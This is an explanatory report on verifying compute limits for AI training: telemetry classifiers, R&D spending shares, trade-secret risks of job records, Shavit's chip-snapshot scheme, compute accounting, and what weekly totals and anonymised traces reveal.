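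Researchers have more recently tried to detect whether a GPU is training a model at all. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier used nine standard counters, read once a second, and distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was usually still above 90% when they trained it on one type of data-centre GPU and tested it on another.

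Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly flagged 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other runs. Even so, it would produce many false alarms on a cluster like Kalos, where training jobs are rare. If only the pretraining jobs in Kalos counted as training, the classifier would flag about 630 of them and about 590 other jobs, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

The same errors are small when measured by GPU time. If the classifier works equally well on large and small jobs, it would miss about 1% of the cluster's GPU time and wrongly add about 0.2%. Whether it does is still unknown, because the study used at most eight GPUs at a time.

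Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electrical current instead. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that weren't in its training data.

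Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser's update at the end of each step, which is limited by memory speed and draws less power than the calculations before it. Every training sample in the study contained at least one complete update, but samples from a large run often wouldn't. Llama 3's steps took about six seconds, Solar Open's about 16 and BLOOM's 108. A random five-second sample would therefore contain a complete update at most about 80% of the time for Llama 3, 30% for Solar Open and 5% for BLOOM. An inspector would need longer recordings for these runs, or a classifier that relied on other parts of the step.

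Unlike ordinary telemetry, the probe does not rely on software that the operator controls and could falsify. Both studies found that accuracy can fall when someone disguises training as other work.

These classifiers may show that a GPU is training something, but they can't divide a development budget the way Acme's researchers did, because a trial run and a final run involve the same operations.

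### The final run and total development

Meta AI's remark that experimentation can take ten times the resources of the final model was about the industry in general. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives estimates for three companies, comparing what each spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 on final runs |
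|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the two Chinese companies' IPO documents. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each released model, converted it into GPU-hours with an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They matched the spending to models released about three months later, since a company pays for training before it releases the model.

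Each step adds uncertainty. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%, with a plausible range of 6 to 24%. Z.ai's spending includes only computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

OpenAI's figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that they are based on projections reported in the press, which gave $3 billion for training models and another $1 billion for "research compute amortization". If these two amounts made up the whole R&D budget, final runs would account for 12% of it.

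Epoch AI counted an OpenAI training run as final only if it produced the version OpenAI released. It left out "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for the final run. A full-scale attempt that OpenAI abandoned would presumably also count as research, however much compute it used.

These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other work had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%.

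SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the GPU-hours that Hugging Face reported, more than six times OpenAI's share. Hugging Face counted the work on one small model, whereas OpenAI's total includes research for future models and ideas that failed. So an outsider who knows only a developer's total R&D GPU-hours can't say much about its largest training run. The share of GPU-hours that goes to that run is much more uncertain than utilisation.

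Acme's 94% for pretraining is compatible with the 10% for OpenAI's final runs because the 94% includes trial runs, abandoned runs and every restart of several models. To work out the final runs' share, one would have to know which of the 647 pretraining tasks in Kalos, and which of those in Seren, led to a released model. The checkpoints each job loaded would show this, but a scheduler's table doesn't normally record them.

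One cluster's records also omit the compute that other groups spent on methods the developer uses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A company that copies such a method from a published paper gets the benefit without running most of the experiments.

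This might explain why MiniMax, which was behind the leading companies, spent a larger share on final runs. But Z.ai was also behind them, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Some developers have begun to publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of the company's own use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and research driven by AI took about 12%. These categories depend on why someone ran a job, which is hard to tell from the hardware. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports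 that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That seems right for the total, but the division by purpose depends much more on the company's own labels.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record more about each research job than a scheduler does. The record would include the job's owner, GPU-hours, code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. The company would sort the jobs using AI and human reviewers and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their compute.

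A simple random sample of 30 jobs from Kalos would contain about one pretraining job, while a sample of 30 weighted by GPU time would contain about 28.

### Whether Acme's proportions are out of date

Developers now do much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. In this training, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the optimiser makes the better ones more likely. The Shanghai laboratory said it was still preparing its systems for workloads such as efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback. Acme's proportions therefore come from a time when pretraining dominated development.

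Pretraining's share has probably fallen since, but there is little direct evidence. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that leading companies will move compute from pretraining to later training stages, synthetic data and experiments. It predicts that 20% of their compute will go to generating synthetic data, 35% to experiments and about 20% to training runs.

OpenAI's recent models suggest that the proportions can change quickly. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI calls an exception to OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more with each generation. Yet the company's total compute spending kept growing, and Epoch AI puts its commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, though this includes serving customers.

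Reinforcement learning also complicates the categories, because a large part of the work is often writing answers, which is inference. Dean and Larsen would count it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A classifier that looks for training might also count GPUs that only write answers as inference, even though those answers are used to train the model. In a scheduler's table, though, a reinforcement-learning job on 1,000 GPUs could look just like pretraining.

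The compute budget would also divide differently in FLOP than in GPU-hours. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because inference uses GPUs less efficiently. If a cluster used 70% of its GPU-hours for pretraining at 35% utilisation and 30% for reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would account for only 11% of the FLOP.

The right utilisation is very uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1 to 10% in their appendix. In the example, reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP would fall to 1% at a utilisation of 1% and rise to 20% at a utilisation of 20%.

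Wang and colleagues collected a newer trace with labelled jobs, called Mars, from a cluster used for large-scale language-model development. It includes source code and logs as well as the usual job records. They report that different types of job still had distinct running times, as in Acme, but they don't say how much of the GPU time went to reinforcement learning.

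## Which records an inspector needs and which can be withheld

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. An inspector checking a compute limit would have to ask about the hardware and compute. How much a developer loses by answering depends on how valuable its records are to competitors and how much detail the inspector needs to see.

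### What a competitor could gain

*Obfuscatory obscanturism*, by Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, lists several risks that Google's engineers had to consider before releasing a month of records from one of its clusters. Performance figures give competitors a target. Google once published a time of 68 seconds for a standard sorting test, and a year later Yahoo's engineers had roughly matched it. This is weak evidence, since Yahoo might have got there anyway. A competitor who knew which components Google needed could bid up their price, and one who knew the total number of machines could estimate the company's finances and capacity. Job names might reveal unannounced products.

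The results of AI training experiments are probably worth more than performance figures. Developers can spend several times as much on research computing as on final training runs. The settings of a final run partly reflect what those experiments found, so a competitor who read those settings in a log could skip some of the work, though it is unclear how much.

A US court found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of stealing a related kind of secret. He copied internal documents from Google while he was starting an AI company in China. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the documents covered Google's custom chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training.

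At the trial in January 2026, the two sides disagreed about what the documents were worth. Prosecutors questioned an MIT computer scientist to show that the technology was secret and extremely valuable, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. An expert for the defence testified that the documents had minimal value to competitors and wouldn't let anyone replicate Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure.

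The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge upheld the theft counts in August but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned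 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret, so the verdict supports the view that details of training infrastructure can be worth protecting. It doesn't show how much a capable competitor would gain from them. The judge found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company running. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) describes a memo in which his lawyers cited this finding.

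The documents were also software designs and descriptions, not job records. In job records, the parallel layout and detailed network telemetry are probably the fields most similar to those documents. Total GPU-hours are much less similar.

Ding pasted text and diagrams from the documents into a notes app, and a Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the author. An inspector who could select text on a screen could do the same, so banning file downloads would not be enough to protect a logbook.

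### Why the records may be worth less than developers fear

Meta, DeepSeek and Marin have all published detailed recipes for large models, so a secret recipe is valuable only for what it adds to the public ones.

Another team's settings may also work poorly. The OPT engineers had GPT-3's published settings and still had to cut the learning rate repeatedly. Some of what they learned has since lost its value, such as how to handle the loss scale, because training runs in bfloat16 normally don't need one.

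Records also leave out much of what makes a model good. For example, a learning-rate curve can show when a team changed its training data but not which texts it used, and restart times can show that a team recovers quickly from failures without revealing the methods it uses.

But Marin's Snowball model was well behind the best open-weight models of similar size, even though Marin's team could read every published recipe. Either the leading developers know things that the public recipes leave out, or the gap comes from their data, computing power and staff.

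An experiment could help distinguish between these explanations. Two teams of similar skill would get the same data and hardware, and one would also get the records of a recent private run. If that team reached the same loss with much less compute, the records would be valuable. Repeating the test with two-year-old records would measure how quickly they lose their value. Repeating it with only weekly GPU-hours would show whether the information needed to check a compute limit would also help a competitor. The test would need fairly large models, because some training problems rarely appear in small ones.

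Developers' treatment of their own old records is easier to check and hints at whether those records are still valuable. A company that still guards a retired model's logs probably thinks they are useful, or at least embarrassing. Without better evidence, it seems sensible for an inspector to assume the recipe is valuable and ask for it only when the rule requires it.

### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

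*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which the developer keeps almost everything about a training run and shows the inspector very little of it. The system relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash.

The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, or sends the hash to a server the inspector trusts.
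2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. It gives the inspector a hashed version.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. The two sides check together, in a way that protects the developer's secrets, that training according to the transcript would have produced the weights that the chip recorded.

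The copies have to come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load different weights beforehand. The last step works because a run's settings and data almost completely determine its weights. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a second plausible transcript that led to the same weights, though this is an unproven assumption. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small differences between chips would keep the results from matching exactly, so the check can repeat only part of the run.

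Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine. For a run that lasts a year, the number per year is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w)

where p is the chance of catching a violation that the inspector wants, q is the smallest share of the developer's chips that could carry out the run, and w is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot since the last round of inspections. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, w is 95%.

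A developer with 16,384 H100s could reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year by running 317 of them at their full rated speed, so q, the share of chips used in the violation, is 1.9%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the inspector would need to examine about 124 chips a year, or roughly ten a month. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so a violator would need more of them and would be easier to catch.

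The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before the run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Inspecting 124 chips is enough to catch a run as it passes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch one as it passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to set the formula's limit at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and examine about 250 chips.

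Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, if each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The system isn't ready to use. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs. Shavit also knew of no reliable way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or, say, simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari and others have since built might help with this.

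The transcript would let an inspector check much more than total compute, including whether the training data contained certain material or how much of the run used reinforcement learning. To check compliance with a rule about those things, the inspector would need to see parts of the recipe that aren't needed to check a compute limit. In either case, the developer has to keep the complete transcript, even though it can often withhold records from the inspector, because nobody can settle a later dispute that depends on a deleted record.

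### Counting the chip time left over

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector verifies as many entries as possible. The inspector doesn't have to understand every job, but the data centre has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

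How much an inspector needs to see depends on the hardware. The 2,416 A100s in Acme's Kalos cluster could have performed at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 184 days at their rated peak. An inspector who confirmed that 17% of the GPU time went to other work could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on that cluster in that period. The table compares this with three months on a newer cluster the size of Llama 3's.

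| Cluster | GPU-hours available | GPU-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP at peak | Share to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos, 184 days | 10.7 million | 8.9 million | 17% |
| 16,384 H100s, 90 days, 16-bit | 35.4 million | 2.8 million | 92% |
| 16,384 H100s, 90 days, 8-bit | 35.4 million | 1.4 million | 96% |

Using the rated peak is very cautious. If both sides agreed that no run achieves more than 50% of the 16-bit peak, the share of the H100 cluster's work to verify would fall from 92% to 84%, which is still a lot. Idle time counts as unverified unless the developer can show that the chips were idle. The totals must also carry over between periods and cover every cluster, because a developer could otherwise start a run in March and finish it in April, or split it between two sites.

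Verifying the entries is the hard part. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, or classifying jobs by measurements such as power use. They expect the reruns to be difficult to arrange, and the classification to be difficult to protect against a government determined to cheat.

They also suggest a physical restriction that would make many job records unnecessary. A data centre could connect chips at high speed within groups of, say, 128, but allow very little data to pass between groups. The chips could still serve a finished model to users, since text requires little data, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the gradients that a large training run needs. An inspector could then check the cables and equipment and exclude those chips from the compute count without asking what jobs they ran. This wouldn't help with a cluster that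 a developer uses for legitimate training.

### Which fields a compute limit requires

Where the rules allow either the hardware formula or the model formula for estimating compute, as the EU's do, a developer that wants to protect its recipe should generally prefer the hardware formula. The model formula would require it to reveal the number of parameters and training tokens.

The table shows what this means for the main fields in training records.

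| Field | Does a compute limit require it? | What it can give away | Coarser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU count | Yes | Cluster size and budget | GPU-hours per week |
| Start and end times | Yes, to calculate GPU-hours | Restarts, stages, staff hours | GPU-hours per week |
| Job name | Only to group jobs by model | Unannounced models, datasets | A code that stays the same after restarts |
| Restart reason | No | Faulty hardware, recipe changes | Omit, or give monthly totals |
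| Checkpoint size | No, but it is a useful check | Number of parameters | Above or below an agreed size |
| Learning rate | No | Planned length, stages, instability | Omit |
| Layout | No | Batch size, text length, rough model size | Omit |
| Telemetry | Only to check reported use | Time per step and layout, if detailed | Hourly averages for the cluster |

Job names are hard to withhold if a limit applies to each model, as the EU's thresholds do, because the inspector has to know which jobs belong together. The developer could replace the names with codes that show this, but could also give one long run two codes, making it look like two runs that are each below the limit.

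The inspector could count all the GPU-hours towards a single model unless the developer proves otherwise. To separate two models, the developer would have to show that no job for one had loaded a checkpoint from the other. Hashes of the checkpoints that each job loaded and saved would be enough to show this if the list was complete, and they would reveal nothing about the weights. A developer whose total was far below the limit wouldn't need to separate its models.

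### OPT-175B as nine weekly totals

The OPT-175B run shows how much detail weekly totals can hide. Suppose an agreement had capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP per model, and the inspector assumed that no run achieves more than 50% of an A100's rated peak. The limit would then be 1.78 million GPU-hours. If Meta reserved 992 GPUs for all 63 days of the run, it used 166,656 GPU-hours in each of nine weeks, or 1.50 million altogether, which is about 280,000 below the limit.

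Those nine numbers would not reveal the roughly 105 restarts, the move from run 11 to run 12 or any change to the learning rate. They would have to be totals of reserved time, because if Meta had reported only the hours the GPUs spent training, a bad week would have produced a low number, and a competitor could have guessed that something had gone wrong.

Meta might also want to round the totals, to obscure the exact number of GPUs. The inspector then has to allow for the largest possible rounding error in each week:

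| Rounded to the nearest | Reported per week | Possible nine-week total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 1.485 to 1.575 million | Below the limit |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 1.125 to 1.575 million | Below the limit |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1.35 to 2.25 million | Can't tell |

Rounding to 100,000 is too coarse, because the limit of 1.78 million lies inside the range of possible totals. Rounding to 50,000 works only because the true figure happened to round down. To be sure of passing, the rounding step times the number of weeks must be smaller than the number of GPU-hours left under the limit, so the step here can be at most about 31,000.

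Rounding the running total would be better than rounding each week's figure, because the errors then don't accumulate. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, OPT's final total would be 1.5 million, so the true value would be at most 1.55 million. That passes comfortably, even though the same rounding failed when Meta applied it to each week's figure.

A developer closer to the limit would have to reveal more. If the inspector assumed the A100's full rated speed instead of 50% of it, OPT's GPU-hours would come to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the cap. Meta could then prove that its GPUs never averaged more than 147 TFLOP/s, which would bring the total down to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That speed figure would reveal something about the quality of Meta's software but very little about the recipe.

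Weekly totals still reveal some changes in a training run. When Meta doubled Llama 3's GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, the total for a full week would have risen from 1.4 million to 2.8 million GPU-hours. But switching to longer texts on the same GPUs wouldn't change the total.

Weekly totals may also be too infrequent for a large cluster. At 50% utilisation, 16,384 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so weekly totals would give an inspector some warning. 100,000 H100s would take a little over two days, so the run could pass the limit before the first report. For the largest clusters, an inspector would need daily totals or an agreement that the developer will announce a large run before it starts.

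### What published traces hide

Companies that release job traces have already had to decide what to remove. Reiss and colleagues prepared Google records covering 29 days in 2011 and a cluster of about 11,000 machines. They replaced job and user names with hashes made with a secret key, so that outsiders couldn't check guesses against them. A job kept the same hash when someone ran it again. They replaced software versions with their rank, so that 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 became 1, 2 and 3. They also rescaled processor and memory figures so that the largest machine had a capacity of 1.0.

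Google relied on selective release to protect its most sensitive information. It released data from only one cluster to hide the size of its fleet. It chose an older cluster to hide its current hardware, and one that ran a varied mix of work so that no especially sensitive service dominated.

Reiss and colleagues rescaled their processor-use figures to hide the original values, though they expected this to fail. Many programs use exactly one processor core, so a chart of processor use has a bump at that point, and anyone who spots it can convert the other figures back to cores. The bump was still visible after the team rounded to the nearest fifth of a core. Adding random noise doesn't solve the problem either, because a reader can average over many similar tasks.

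GPU counts would be even easier to recover. Since most jobs on such clusters use a single GPU, the most common rescaled value would probably represent one GPU, and a reader could work out the other counts from it.

Times are also hard to make safe to release. Reiss and colleagues point out that someone could identify Gmail's jobs, despite their coded names, by matching a burst of failures to the date of a publicised outage. They suggest shifting all the times to a new starting point, but Google disclosed the real one. The documentation by Wilkes and Reiss, in *clusterdata-2011-2*, states that the trace begins at 19:00 Eastern time on 1 May 2011. Alibaba shifted the dates in its 2020 trace but kept the time of day and the day of the week, preserving daily and weekly patterns of work.

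More recent traces of AI work keep a good deal of detail. In two weeks of records from August 2023, Alibaba concealed the identities of users, customers and clusters but kept each job's start and end times and the type of model, such as GPT or Llama. The Shanghai laboratory's job table, released with *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, omits working directories and job names but includes a code for each user, the type of job, the number of GPUs and the exact times.

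An inspector could still calculate GPU-hours from the Shanghai table, because the laboratory removed names and kept quantities. Google's approach would be less suitable for inspections, because checking a compute limit requires real units and complete coverage, the two things Google most wanted to avoid releasing. Nobody could compare rescaled figures with a limit without undoing the rescaling, and a trace of one chosen cluster doesn't cover the others.

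Differential privacy adds noise to totals to hide whether any single record is in the data. But in a cluster like Kalos, a few large jobs use most of the GPU time, so noise large enough to hide one of them could also hide a violation.

Written text is the hardest kind of record to redact. Reiss and colleagues say that companies generally can't release free-form logs without a lot of work, because fragments of sensitive data turn up in unexpected places. For example, Meta's note about a faulty chip happened to mention a model with 2 trillion parameters. Logbooks and runtime logs are therefore better viewed on site than released in edited form.

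### Managed access to job records

An inspection could combine these methods so that most of the records never leave the developer's premises:

1. Each week, the developer reports the GPU-hours used on each type of chip. It also sends a hash of every row in the full job table, adding a different secret random number to each row first.
2. The inspector picks some of the GPU time at random and asks to see the jobs that used it.
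3. The developer shows those rows on its own screen, with names and settings covered, and reveals their random numbers. The inspector can then check that the rows match the earlier hashes.
4. If a row looks suspicious, the inspector can ask to see the job's code or runtime log under stricter conditions, or ask the developer to repeat part of the job in a facility they both trust.

The developer hashes each job row with its own random number because each row has few possible values. Without that number, an inspector or a hacker could try every plausible combination of GPU count and time until one produced the right hash. Using a different number for each row also lets the developer reveal one job without exposing the rest.

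The inspector should sample by GPU time rather than by job, as Dean and Larsen suggested for research projects. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed would use 7.9% of the GPU time available to 16,384 H100s over three months, and thirty random draws would miss it about 8% of the time. If the run used only 2% of the GPU time on a larger cluster, thirty draws would miss it more than half the time. The inspector would then need about 114 draws for a 90% chance of catching it. These figures assume that the inspector would recognise the run, which may be optimistic if the developer has disguised it.

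Developers can falsify any of these records, so inspectors also need independent checks, such as counting the chips, measuring the power supply and interviewing staff.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would place outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, where they could read a logbook or look at a learning-rate curve without taking a copy away. They would still remember what they saw, though, and might later work for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before changing jobs would reduce that risk. These measures would also help the developer in court, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.
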